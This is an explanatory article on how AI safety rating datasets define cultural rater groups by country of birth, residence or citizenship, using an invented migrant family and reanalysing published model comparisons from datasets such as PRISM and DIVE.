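# Origin, Residence or Citizenship: Defining Cultural Rater Groups for AI Safety Data

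## What rater groups are, and what origin, residence and citizenship record

In AI safety work, a rater is a person whom a developer pays or recruits to judge whether content is harmful. The content is usually a model's output, such as a chatbot's reply or an image generated from a written prompt. A rater group, or stratum, is a set of raters who share an attribute, commonly an age band or gender. The developer recruits each group up to a target number and analyses its members' ratings together. Developers who want their safety data to reflect more than one culture usually group raters by country as well, but a rater's country is harder to assign than their age. A person can be born in one country, live in a second and hold the passport of a third, so the developer has to decide which of these facts makes somebody a Nigerian or a British rater.

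### Safety ratings and what developers do with them

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, showed raters short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The raters answered "no", "yes" or "unsure" to questions about topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and any "yes" counted as a reason to call the conversation unsafe. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had raters score AI-generated images on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Raters could also choose "unsure", for instance when they did not recognise a cultural reference.

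Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it. A Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57 on the first question and 0.53 on the second, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The same measure for women and men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. The first question is therefore more useful for comparing groups, since the second partly asks raters to guess at a common view.

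The best-known way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning with human feedback, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, raters rank possible outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters have ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Some newer methods skip the last two steps and train the main model on the preferences directly. In either case, if the developer discards a minority view when combining the rankings, no later step restores it.

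Ratings can also change a developer's written rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank responses to contested prompts. It compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI revised parts of the document in response to the disagreements. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned criteria from the same participants into checklists for scoring model responses. They caution that a different population would produce different checklists and scores.

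### Pluralistic alignment and the place of culture

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumption, made when training on combined preferences, that a model should fit the average human preference and treat variation around it as noise. Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that take account of differing human values instead of one averaged judgment. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a given perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would give it.

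The last of these has a compact formal statement, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* an answer and *g* the group of people whom the model should match. The left side is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the right side is how often people in *g* give it. Wu and Bodhwani insist that *g* be stated explicitly, because a model can match a population overall without matching any group within it. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

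The formula doesn't specify who belongs to *g*. In a hypothetical sample of 100 raters living in Britain, 80 were born there and 20 were born in Bangladesh. Suppose 30% of the British-born raters and 60% of the Bangladesh-born raters call an output harmful. The share of British raters who call it harmful is then 36% if the group is defined by current residence and 30% if it is defined by birthplace. The model's target therefore changes with the definition, even though the ratings stay the same.

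Researchers consider a rater's country because age, gender and ethnicity may miss differences between raters. Rastogi and colleagues built their rater pool from 30 combinations of those three attributes. Such a scheme puts a South Asian woman raised in Dhaka and a South Asian woman of the same age raised in London into one group. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) argues that the two may have grown up with different shared norms about what counts as harmful. It argues that safety data should record this difference, and uses a map to do so.

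### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since the early 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to derive two axes for plotting each country's average answers. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis runs from traditional to secular values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Countries with similar positions form cultural zones, such as Confucian, English-Speaking and African-Islamic. History and religion shape the zones more than distance does, which is why the Philippines is in the Latin America zone. Most countries become more secular and self-expressive as they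 grow richer and better educated, but their relative positions have stayed very stable.

One comment in the data that Saakyan and colleagues analysed illustrates why the axes might matter for safety. It expresses disgust at how slowly the Roman Catholic Church learns. None of the eight raters from countries with secular, self-expressive averages judged it harmful, while all five from countries with traditional, self-expressive averages did. Thirteen raters is a very small sample, and they say that other disagreements in their data have no such obvious explanation.

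The map also describes countries much better than it describes people. According to Saakyan and colleagues, the two axes explain over 70% of the variation between countries, but most variation in values is within countries. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018) cites an average of 0.08 for World Values Survey questions, on a scale where 0 means that all variation lies within groups and 1 means that it all lies between them. Even with a perfectly chosen country label, a developer would know rather little about how an individual rater will answer.

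### Five variables and one family

To place a rater on such a map, a developer has to assign that person a country using one of five possible variables.

Country of birth is the usual measure of origin for people who have migrated. It never changes and takes one question to collect. Parents' country of birth extends origin back a generation. Country of residence is where the rater lives now. Saakyan and colleagues distrust it because a newcomer may have had little time to take on local attitudes. Country of longest residence is where the rater has spent the most years. Citizenship, or nationality, is legal membership of a state. A person can be a citizen of two states, and Saakyan and colleagues note that raters on crowd-working platforms may report whichever nationality brings higher pay.

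A rater's countries of origin, residence and citizenship often differ in the pools that developers recruit. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. Rastogi and colleagues' raters lived only in Britain and the United States, but Saakyan and colleagues counted 50 countries of birth and 40 nationalities among them.

An invented family shows how a person's origin, residence and citizenship can differ. Rehana was born in Bangladesh, moved to London at 21 and is now 50. She holds a British passport. Her daughter Tania, who is 24, was born in London and has always lived there. Tania is a British citizen, and her father was also born in Bangladesh. Rehana's brother Kamal, who is 44, left Bangladesh at 32 to work in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and remains a Bangladeshi citizen.

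| Variable | Rehana | Tania | Kamal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Bangladesh | UK | Bangladesh |
| Parents' country of birth | Bangladesh | Bangladesh | Bangladesh |
| Country of residence | UK | UK | UAE |
| Country of longest residence | UK | UK | Bangladesh |
| Citizenship | UK | UK | Bangladesh |
| Migrant generation | First | Second | First |

No two members of the family are in the same group under every variable. Birthplace groups Rehana with her brother but not with her daughter, Tania. Residence, longest residence and citizenship group Rehana with Tania but not with her brother. Only parents' birthplace puts all three in one group, and it is also the only variable that distinguishes Tania from a Londoner whose grandparents were Londoners.

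Some of these entries depend on when the rater is asked or how the form is designed. Rehana's longest residence was Bangladesh until she was 42, when she had lived in London for as long as in Bangladesh. If she had rated chatbot replies at 40 and again at 45, she would have counted as Bangladeshi in the first study and British in the second, even though she had not moved in between. If she has kept her Bangladeshi citizenship as well as her British one, she has to choose between them on a form with one box, or the analyst has to choose if the form has room for both.

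Kamal's case shows a different difficulty, which arises when researchers group countries into cultural zones. The World Values Survey's 2020 version of *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map* puts Bangladesh in the African-Islamic zone and Britain in the English-Speaking zone. Birth, longest residence or citizenship would therefore place Kamal in the African-Islamic zone. The UAE may have no zone, since the survey does not cover every country, and Saakyan and colleagues dropped raters from the UAE when they assigned zones. Using present residence could therefore exclude Kamal from the analysis rather than put him in the wrong cultural group.

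In the last row of the table, first-generation migrants are people who moved themselves, and the second generation are people born in the new country to at least one migrant parent. Mesoudi defines the first generation more narrowly, as people born and raised in one country who moved to another after the age of 14. Rehana and Kamal qualify under either definition. A child who came to London at six would be a first-generation migrant only under the broad definition, although her schooling would have been much closer to Tania's than to Rehana's. Studies of migrants that use different age cut-offs may therefore cover different people.

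### What the variables leave out

All five variables record places, dates or legal facts. None of them records acculturation, the change in attitudes or habits that follows sustained contact with another culture. In *Integration and Multiculturalism*, the psychologist John Berry (2011) distinguishes four acculturation strategies by how far migrants wish to maintain their group's culture and identity, and how far they wish to deal daily with other groups in the larger society. Integration means wanting both, assimilation means giving up the heritage culture for the new one, separation means keeping the heritage culture and avoiding the wider society, and marginalisation means having little attachment to either. Rehana could have followed any of the four in her 29 years in London, and her column in the table would be the same.

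### Two separate questions

It is tempting to ask which variable captures a rater's "real" culture. That runs together two questions with different kinds of answer.

One question is whether Rehana's birth in Bangladesh or her residence in London better predicts how she will rate a particular reply. A developer can in principle answer this from rating data, and country of birth has been the best predictor in the few comparisons made so far. The other question is whose judgments the ratings should represent. They might represent everyone who lives in Britain, British citizens, or people brought up in Bangladesh wherever they live now. Rating data can't settle this, because the choice depends on what the developer wants the ratings for and to whom it is accountable.

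Coyne's account of what raters are for helps to separate prediction from representation. A developer may treat raters' judgments as evidence, for example of whether a community finds an output offensive. Or it may give raters some authority over how the model behaves, in which case they matter because of who they are. Coyne thinks a group of raters can have such authority only if it is a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by it. These two roles don't match prediction and representation exactly, since a representative sample of a community can also provide evidence about its standards. But they explain why the same rater can be right for one purpose and doubtful for another. If the ratings are meant to represent the residents of Britain, Rehana belongs in the sample whether she answers like her neighbours or like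 her cousins in Dhaka. If a developer with no raters in Bangladesh recruits her in London to stand in for people who live in Bangladesh, she is suitable only if she still judges as they do.

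## How existing datasets decide which culture a rater belongs to

Most safety datasets don't show where any of their raters come from. To find the exceptions, Saakyan and colleagues followed the citations of three well-known datasets. They also searched the papers of the main conferences in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and fairness for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety". Of the 1,062 candidate records they found, eight qualified. To qualify, a dataset had to link its ratings both to the raters' demographics, such as age and gender, and to some fact about their country.

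These eight datasets are most of the data available for comparing country variables on safety ratings, so it matters how their makers found and labelled their raters. Eight out of 1,062 is not the share of all safety datasets that record culture, because the keyword search presumably also caught papers with no human ratings, and a dataset that recorded countries but no demographics would have been excluded.

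### The eight datasets

The table gives figures from Saakyan and colleagues, which exclude some raters with missing or unusable answers. In a crossed design, raters from every country judge the same items, while in a nested design each country's raters judge a separate set.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Country variables (number of countries) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | Birth (50), nationality (40), residence (2) | Shared items, no balancing by country |
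| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | Birth, nationality and longest residence (10), residence (22) | Nested |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | Birth (69), residence (34) | One rater per item |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | Residence (2) | Crossed |
| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | 505 | Longest residence (16), residence (11) | Shared items, no balancing by country |
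| D3 | Possibly offensive text | 4,309 | Residence (21) | Crossed |
| CREHate | Possible hate speech | 1,039 | Nationality (5) | Crossed |
| Severity | 66 harmful topics | 1,416 | Residence (8) | Crossed |

DIVE is the image dataset of Rastogi and colleagues, and DICES-990 contains 990 of the chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues collected. The NLPositionality figure may count some people twice, because the dataset's IDs are for sessions rather than individuals.

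The design limits what we can conclude from a difference between countries. Suppose Nigerian raters in a nested study find more stereotypes in images of Nigeria than Japanese raters find in images of Japan. The Nigerian raters may be stricter, or the image generator may be worse at depicting Nigeria, and the ratings can't show which. PRISM has a similar problem, since each person rated only conversations they started themselves. A crossed design, in which every group rates the same items, avoids this problem. But sharing items isn't enough if nearly all the raters come from similar places. NLPositionality's raters had 16 different countries of longest residence, yet 97% of them belonged to a single cultural zone.

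Four of the eight datasets record only one country variable. In three of them, D3, DICES-990 and Severity, that variable is where the rater lived when they took part. These three datasets hold about 5,800 of the roughly 9,700 raters in the table, so for about three raters in five, analysts cannot tell who had just moved to the country. None of the eight datasets appears to record where a rater's parents were born.

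To assign every rater a cultural zone, Saakyan and colleagues used the best variable each dataset offered. They preferred birthplace or longest residence to present residence, and birthplace to nationality. A rater's zone therefore depends on birthplace in DIVE, CulturalFrames and PRISM, on longest residence in NLPositionality, on nationality in CREHate, and on present residence in the other three datasets. A statement about "cultural zone" across all eight datasets combines these four definitions of belonging.

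The choice of variable also determines who is left out of the analysis. Sri Lanka, Sudan and Cuba, like the UAE, had no zone, so people born there were excluded from the analysis of both DIVE and PRISM. If Saakyan and colleagues had used residence, a DIVE rater born in Sri Lanka but living in London would have been included in the English-Speaking zone.

Few of these teams recruited with a theory of culture in mind. CulturalFrames used the World Values Survey to plan its recruitment. D3 and CREHate used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures, which began with a survey of IBM employees, but only in side analyses. No team set quotas for cultural background together with age, gender and ethnicity.

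### Recruiting by where people live

D3 covers the most countries of any dataset that relies on residence alone, and it balances gender and age within each cultural zone. This balancing prevents comparisons between zones from being distorted by, for example, a Latin American group made up mostly of young men. It doesn't account for migration, so someone who moved from Seoul to São Paulo a month before the study would count as Brazilian.

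Severity covers eight countries, including Egypt and the Philippines. A Filipino nurse who had just moved to Cairo would count as an Egyptian rater, while her sister in Manila, who grew up in the same house, would count as a Filipino rater. Such cases do little harm if they are rare, but nobody can check how rare they are without a record of birthplace.

DIVE also draws on residents of two countries, but its pool is very different because Rastogi and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each combination of gender, age and ethnicity through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Five ethnic groups had equal shares, so about 40% of the raters were South or East Asian and about 20% were Latinx. Such quotas in Britain and the United States probably bring in many migrants and children of migrants, which would explain the many countries of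 birth.

This makes DIVE useful for comparing birthplace with nationality, but every rater born in India had left the country. People who emigrate may differ from those who stay, and living abroad may also have changed their views. DIVE can show whether Indian-born residents of Britain and America rate images differently from other residents of those countries, but it has no raters in India to compare them with.

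*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited people in two ways. In Britain and the United States, it used samples of at least 300 people each, which Prolific matched to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, it used 33 separate country studies, with quotas meant to give each region a similar number of people. All participants had to speak English. The full dataset has 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The table has fewer, partly because Saakyan and colleagues removed people who had declined to give their age, gender or ethnicity.

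A sample that matches the census on ethnicity may not match it on migration. A British sample can have the right share of Asian participants but far too many, or too few, who were born in Asia. PRISM covers many countries, but outside Britain and America some of its groups are tiny. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, decided against using PRISM to train models for particular countries because it had nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

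### Recruiting by where people come from

CulturalFrames comes closest to recruiting by origin. According to Saakyan and colleagues, each rater's country of birth, nationality and country of longest residence are the same. The 379 raters come from ten countries but live in 22, so at least 12 of them, and possibly many more, are emigrants.

These emigrants have all spent more of their lives in their country of origin than anywhere else. Kamal would fit this pattern, but his sister Rehana would not, because she has a British passport and has lived longer in London. Such a pool lacks people who moved young, moved long ago or changed citizenship. Their absence makes the country labels cleaner, but it also removes the raters for whom birthplace and residence would give the most different predictions.

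CREHate groups its raters by nationality alone, as Australian, British, Singaporean, South African or American. Under this rule, a person who became a British citizen last year counts as British wherever they live, but someone who has lived in Leeds for 30 years on a Bangladeshi passport does not. Since the dataset records neither birthplace nor residence, an analyst can't tell naturalised citizens from those born in the country, or emigrants from people who never left.

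### Rules from 2025 and 2026

More recent projects assign people to cultures in other ways. Most collect preferences or judgments of appropriate behaviour rather than ratings of harm, but they face the same recruitment problem.

One approach adds a language requirement to residence. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built the Community Alignment dataset from the choices of 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Outside India, they confirmed that each person was a native speaker of the country's language. In India, they assigned each person to Hindi or English, whichever that person knew better. A native-language rule excludes many recent migrants without asking anyone about migration. For example, a Bangladeshi who moved to Milan as an adult would fail it, while his Italian-born daughter would probably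 pass. The rule works less well for languages spoken in several countries, since a newcomer to Paris from Dakar who grew up speaking French would also pass.

The same project gave its task instructions in English, and the company that supplied the raters screened them for some knowledge of the language. This requirement can make a pool of native speakers less representative of their culture. Native Italian speakers who can follow English instructions, for example, are likely to be better educated and more used to foreign media than Italians in general. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English.

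Zhang and colleagues also had the polling firm YouGov survey 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. These separate samples matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. People answered in local languages, with half of the Indian sample using English. The survey represents each country's residents much more closely than the dataset does, although it also had no target for the share of migrants.

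A second approach is to ask people what culture they belong to. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studies which style of reply people in eight countries find most appropriate, for instance when a friend asks about a failed exam. The team recruited 24 people, three per country. Sixteen came through Prolific, where the team used the nationality screener, which shows a study only to people with a chosen nationality in their profile. Before starting, these raters had to describe their cultural background and name the culture they knew best, and the team checked that the answer matched their nationality. The instructions then told them to think of the culture they grew up in.

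This check would catch a rater with a Nigerian passport who had grown up in Toronto and described herself as Canadian. It could miss a rater who guessed why the platform had offered them the study and gave the expected answer. It also applied only to the Prolific raters. The other eight were volunteers from the team's university, the University of Pennsylvania, and included two of the three raters for China and two of the three for Korea. Havaldar and colleagues describe the volunteers as having American, Indian, Chinese and Korean backgrounds. A Korean background could mean a student who had arrived from Seoul the year before or an American with Korean parents.

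With groups this small, one unusual rater has a large effect. If all three raters for a country would give a conversation a 2 on the study's five-point scale of styles, replacing one of them with someone who chooses 5 raises the country's average to 3. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) used five raters for each of 12 countries to judge whether chatbots showed behaviours such as political bias, and took the majority answer as the country's view. If the five split three to two, one rater changing their mind or being misassigned can reverse the result. *CuBEs* treats country as a stand-in for culture and acknowledges that this risks hiding differences of class, religion and ethnicity within a country.

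Agarwal and colleagues built their dataset from existing answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart instead of recruiting raters. They had language models turn each respondent's answers into invented questions for a chatbot, each with one reply the person would presumably like and one they wouldn't. They chose five countries for their own tests and picked the other 15 by repeatedly drawing a country from whichever cultural zone had the fewest countries so far. In each country, they selected 100 respondents to match the population by sex, age and education.

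Choosing countries by zone broadens the dataset's coverage, but it doesn't determine who belongs to each country. That depends on the surveys, which use face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples, so a respondent's country is in effect where the interview took place. The method is also less direct than those of the other datasets, because no respondent saw the questions or replies written in their name.

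Agarwal and colleagues did recruit 176 evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan to test models trained on the result. They asked each evaluator which of two replies was more typical of values commonly held in their country, and asked separately about the evaluator's own values. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. To answer a question about typical values, a rater needs to know the country well but needn't be typical of it. After 29 years in London, Rehana might answer such a question about Bangladesh quite accurately, or she might describe the country as it was when she left.

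### What the recruitment platforms add

Prolific supplied raters for several of these projects, and the quality of its profile data limits how accurately any rule can assign raters to cultures. Kirk and colleagues asked participants again in their own survey where they were born and where they lived. Some named countries for which the team had run no study, and the team gives outdated or incorrect Prolific details as one reason. It kept these participants in the dataset. In DIVE, some country-of-birth entries contain only a marker for expired data, which suggests that the information came from stored profiles rather than from a question in the study.

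The supply of people is a harder limit. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States were heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. Havaldar and colleagues chose their eight countries because they had many Prolific users. Agarwal and colleagues also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but could not find enough people there to evaluate them. Even where there are enough people, they may not be representative. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men.

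Such a shortage gives developers a practical reason to group raters by birthplace or nationality. A developer who can't find 50 people in Harare may find 50 Zimbabweans in Leeds and Johannesburg. They will get the same label in the dataset as raters in Harare, and unless the developer also records residence, users of the data won't know that they live abroad.

### Whom each rule leaves out

A rule based on one variable assigns a country to everyone who answers the question, but a rule that combines several facts can leave a person with none. The next table applies four of these combined rules to Rehana, Tania and Kamal, as if each project had recruited in Britain, Bangladesh and the UAE, and assuming that Tania's native language is English and that her mother and uncle grew up speaking Bengali. The last rule, which is hypothetical, requires a person to have lived in a country for the past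 ten years and to have two parents born there.

| Rule | Rehana | Tania | Kamal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth, nationality and longest residence agree (CulturalFrames) | No group | UK | Bangladesh |
| Resident and native speaker (Zhang and colleagues) | No group | UK | No group |
| Nationality matches self-described culture (Havaldar and colleagues) | UK, if she calls herself British | UK, if she calls herself British | Bangladesh, if he calls himself Bangladeshi |
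| Ten years' residence and two native-born parents (hypothetical) | No group | No group | No group |

Rehana fares worst under the three rules that researchers have used. Although she has lived in London for most of her life, two of them would exclude her from both the British and Bangladeshi groups. The third would place her in the British group only if she described her culture as British. A pool without long-settled migrants like her can't represent everyone who lives in Britain.

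Recent migrants are easier to classify, but two datasets could assign the same person to different cultures. Residence rules group migrants with people in their new country, the CulturalFrames rule groups them with people in the country they left, and a native-language rule usually excludes them.

Most rules admit Tania without recording her family's history. Every country variable in the eight datasets classifies her as British. Six of the datasets also record ethnicity, which gives a partial clue, but "Asian" or even "South Asian" doesn't distinguish Bangladeshi parents from Indian ones, or a migrant's daughter from a migrant's great-granddaughter. The other two, D3 and CulturalFrames, don't record ethnicity. The hypothetical ten-year rule would separate her from Londoners with British-born parents only by excluding her from the data. To find out whether the second generation rates harm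 differently, a developer would have to admit people like Tania and ask where their parents were born.

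## Testing the variables against actual safety ratings

Three of the eight datasets allow a direct comparison of country variables. PRISM records country of birth and residence, DIVE records country of birth and nationality, and NLPositionality records countries of longest and present residence. Saakyan and colleagues used all three to test which variable best predicts how harmful a rater finds an item. Country of birth predicted ratings much better than nationality and slightly better than residence. The comparison of longest with present residence was inconclusive.

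### A model of a single rating

Each DIVE rater judged about 50 images. If a strict rater born in Nigeria gives all 50 high scores, an analyst has learned about one strict person, and shouldn't count 50 separate pieces of evidence about people born in Nigeria. Saakyan and colleagues therefore used multilevel models, regressions that separate variation due to raters, items and groups. Their starting model has no culture in it:

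$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here *H* is the score that rater *i* gives item *j*, and β₀ is the average score. The term *u* is how far above or below average this rater tends to score, *v* is how much higher or lower this item tends to score than others, and ε is the remainder. The variance of *u* across raters, called the rater variance, measures how much raters differ in strictness.

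The cultural model adds one term:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta}_C^{\top}\mathbf{C}_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

**C** marks the rater's cultural zone, and **β** gives each zone's average difference from the English-Speaking zone. Suppose the average score is 1.0, raters in the African-Islamic zone score 0.3 higher, and a certain image draws scores 0.5 above average. If Rehana gives it 2.0 and the analyst groups raters by birth, the model attributes 0.3 of her score to her zone and 0.2 to her own strictness. If the analyst groups raters by residence, she belongs to the English-Speaking zone, and the model attributes the whole 0.5 to her own strictness. The better country variable is the one for which the model attributes less to individual strictness.

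For yes-or-no ratings, the same terms predict the log odds that a rater says "harmful". In PRISM, only one person rated each conversation, so the model can't separate the conversation's effect on the rating from the rater's. The PRISM model instead uses terms for the chatbot, the company that made it, the type of conversation and the rater's familiarity with chatbots.

### How to tell which model is better

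Log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the data. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed ratings, and a higher value means a better fit. Adding terms, even useless ones, can only raise it, so an analyst has to check whether the rise is larger than chance would produce.

The likelihood ratio test doubles the rise in log-likelihood and compares the result with the values expected from adding terms with no real effect. In PRISM, adding the zone of the rater's birth country raised the log-likelihood from −29,743.9 to −29,733.3, which gives a test value of about 21.3 for seven extra parameters. If those parameters had no real effect, a value at least this large would occur only about three times in a thousand (*p* = 0.003).

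This test works only when one model contains the other. The birth model doesn't contain the residence model, or the reverse, so comparing them requires another measure. Saakyan and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where *k* is the number of parameters and ln *L* is the log-likelihood. Lower is better, and every extra parameter costs two points. The birth model for PRISM has 16 parameters, so its AIC is 32 + 59,466.6, or about 59,498.5 once rounding is taken into account. Only differences between models of the same data matter. A difference of Δ points corresponds to an evidence ratio of *e* to the power Δ/2 in favour of the model with the lower AIC.

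### The order of preference and the three comparisons

When assigning zones, Saakyan and colleagues preferred a rater's country of birth or longest residence to their present residence, because the rater may have only just arrived. They also preferred birth to nationality, because dual nationals may choose which nationality to report to get higher pay. They didn't rank birth against longest residence, so their order can't settle whether Rehana is Bangladeshi or British. None of the eight datasets could settle this either, since only CulturalFrames records both birth and longest residence, and the two never differ there.

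The comparisons in their appendix were meant to check this order. Each model converts the rater's country into a cultural zone, and the *p*-value comes from comparing that model with the one without a culture term.

| Dataset | Country variable | Parameters | AIC | Change from no culture | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | None | 9 | 59,505.8 | – | – |
| PRISM | Birth | 16 | 59,498.5 | −7.3 | 0.003 |
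| PRISM | Residence | 15 | 59,501.6 | −4.2 | 0.013 |
| PRISM | Birth and residence combined | 31 | 59,517.4 | +11.6 | 0.071 |
| DIVE | None | 5 | 84,658.1 | – | – |
| DIVE | Birth | 12 | 84,650.6 | −7.5 | 0.003 |
| DIVE | Nationality | 13 | 84,665.1 | +7.0 | 0.344 |
| NLPositionality | None | 3 | 5,273.4 | – | – |
| NLPositionality | Longest residence | 8 | 5,277.7 | +4.3 | 0.344 |
| NLPositionality | Residence | 7 | 5,278.5 | +5.1 | 0.581 |

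The preferred variable has the lower AIC in every pair, which Saakyan and colleagues take as support for their order. But the three results differ greatly in strength.

NLPositionality provides almost no support for either variable, because both of its cultural models do worse than the model without culture. The two cultural models differ by 0.8 points, an evidence ratio of about 1.5. Nearly all the raters are in one cultural zone, so only about 15 people represent all the other zones.

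### Birth against residence in PRISM

PRISM is the only dataset in which birth and residence have been compared, and both predict its ratings. Birth predicts them better by 3.1 points, an evidence ratio of about 4.7. That is only slightly stronger than the evidence from two heads in a row that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, which is 4 to 1.

Birth's lead also depends on how heavily the criterion penalises extra parameters. Birth needs one more parameter than residence because the raters were born in eight zones but live in only seven. Before any penalty, birth is ahead by 5.1 points. AIC subtracts two points for the extra parameter, so birth stays ahead. The stricter Bayesian information criterion subtracts the logarithm of the number of ratings, about 8.9 points here, which would put residence ahead of birth and the model without culture ahead of both. AIC is a reasonable choice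 when the aim is prediction, but birth's lead is fragile because it disappears under another standard criterion.

Combining birth zone and residence zone doesn't noticeably improve on using either alone. The combined model gives each pairing of the two its own estimate. People born in Latin America and living in Protestant Europe, for example, can differ from both Latin Americans at home and native Protestant Europeans. Because the combined model contains both simpler models, a likelihood ratio test can compare it with each. From the published figures, the test statistic is 11.1 against birth alone (15 extra parameters, *p* ≈ 0.74) and 16.3 against residence alone (16 extra parameters, *p* ≈ 0.43), about what we would expect if the extra parameters had no real effect.

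A simpler combination would add one number for the rater's birth zone to another for their residence zone. Saakyan and colleagues don't report this additive model, but it is a special case of the combined model, so it can't fit better. If it fit equally well, their figures would give it an AIC of 59,499.4 with 22 parameters, 0.9 points worse than birth alone. Even then, adding residence to birth wouldn't be a significant improvement (*p* ≈ 0.08), although adding birth to residence could be (*p* ≈ 0.02). This adds slightly to the case for birth.

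How far these results can be trusted depends on how many raters were born in one cultural zone and live in another, because the two models differ only in how they treat those people. Both treat a Londoner born in Leeds the same way, and also one born in Sydney, since Australia is in the same zone as Britain. Saakyan and colleagues don't report how many raters have changed zones. The raters they analysed were born in 69 countries and lived in 34, so at least 35 must live outside their country of birth, which is under 3% of the 1,303 raters. The parameter count shows that the combined model distinguishes 23 pairings of birth and residence zones. At most seven of these can have the same zone twice, so at least 16 people live outside their birth zone. The true numbers are probably higher. PRISM is public and includes both countries for each rater, so anyone could count the migrants, but until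 someone does, the comparison is hard to interpret. If there are only a few dozen, the finding that residence adds nothing to birth may just mean that the sample was too small to detect an effect.

Two features of the ratings complicate the result further. First, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to evaluate the chatbot whose first answer they had scored highest. The harm score in these models is 100 minus a safety score from that evaluation, so it measures how unsafe people found a reply from the chatbot they liked best. Second, participants chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found that people with different backgrounds, including different birth regions, sometimes chose different ones. A higher average harm score for one zone may therefore reflect what its members talked about.

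The differences between zones are also hard to explain by the two values that the Inglehart–Welzel map measures. People born in the Confucian zone gave harm scores 7.2 points higher on the 100-point scale than people born in the English-Speaking zone. Scores were 4.6 points higher for Latin America and 4.7 points higher for Protestant Europe, and the other four zones didn't differ clearly from the English-Speaking zone. The three zones with higher scores lie in quite different parts of the map. When Saakyan and colleagues replaced zones with the birth country's position on the map's axes, birthplace no longer predicted PRISM ratings (*p* between 0.65 and 0.90, depending on the version).

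### Birth against nationality in DIVE

In DIVE, the lead of country of birth over nationality is much clearer, at 14.5 points, or an evidence ratio of about 1,400. No choice of penalty could reverse it, because the birth model fits better with fewer parameters. The nationality model does worse than a model with no culture term. One likely reason is that grouping by nationality puts naturalised migrants such as Rehana with people born in their new country.

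DIVE also allows a test of birth zone that PRISM doesn't. All DIVE raters live in Britain or the United States, which are both in the English-Speaking zone, so differences between birth zones can't be due to raters' current zone of residence. Raters born in the African-Islamic zone scored images 0.33 points higher on the five-point scale than those born in the English-Speaking zone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). No other birth zone differed clearly. Taken alone, this suggests that something associated with origin lasts after people move.

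But adding birth zone does not significantly improve a model that already includes ethnicity, age and gender (*p* = 0.581), and it worsens AIC by 8.4 points. In the combined model, the difference for people born in the African-Islamic zone falls from 0.33 to 0.18, and the difference between Black and East Asian raters falls from 0.31 to 0.25. Both estimates shrink because ethnicity and birth zone partly overlap. In DIVE's ethnically balanced pool, a rater's ethnicity is already a fair guide to where they or their family came from.

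This leaves at least two explanations. Black raters may find more images harmful because of their experiences in Britain and the United States, in which case the apparent effect of an African birthplace is mostly an effect of ethnicity. Or ethnicity may predict ratings partly because families pass on attitudes from their countries of origin. In that case Tania, who was born in London, might rate more like her Bangladeshi mother than her birthplace suggests. DIVE doesn't record parents' birthplace, so it's hard to tell from its data which explanation is right. Birthplace may have predicted ratings better than nationality because it is a better clue to a rater's ethnicity, and an analyst who already has ethnicity may need neither variable.

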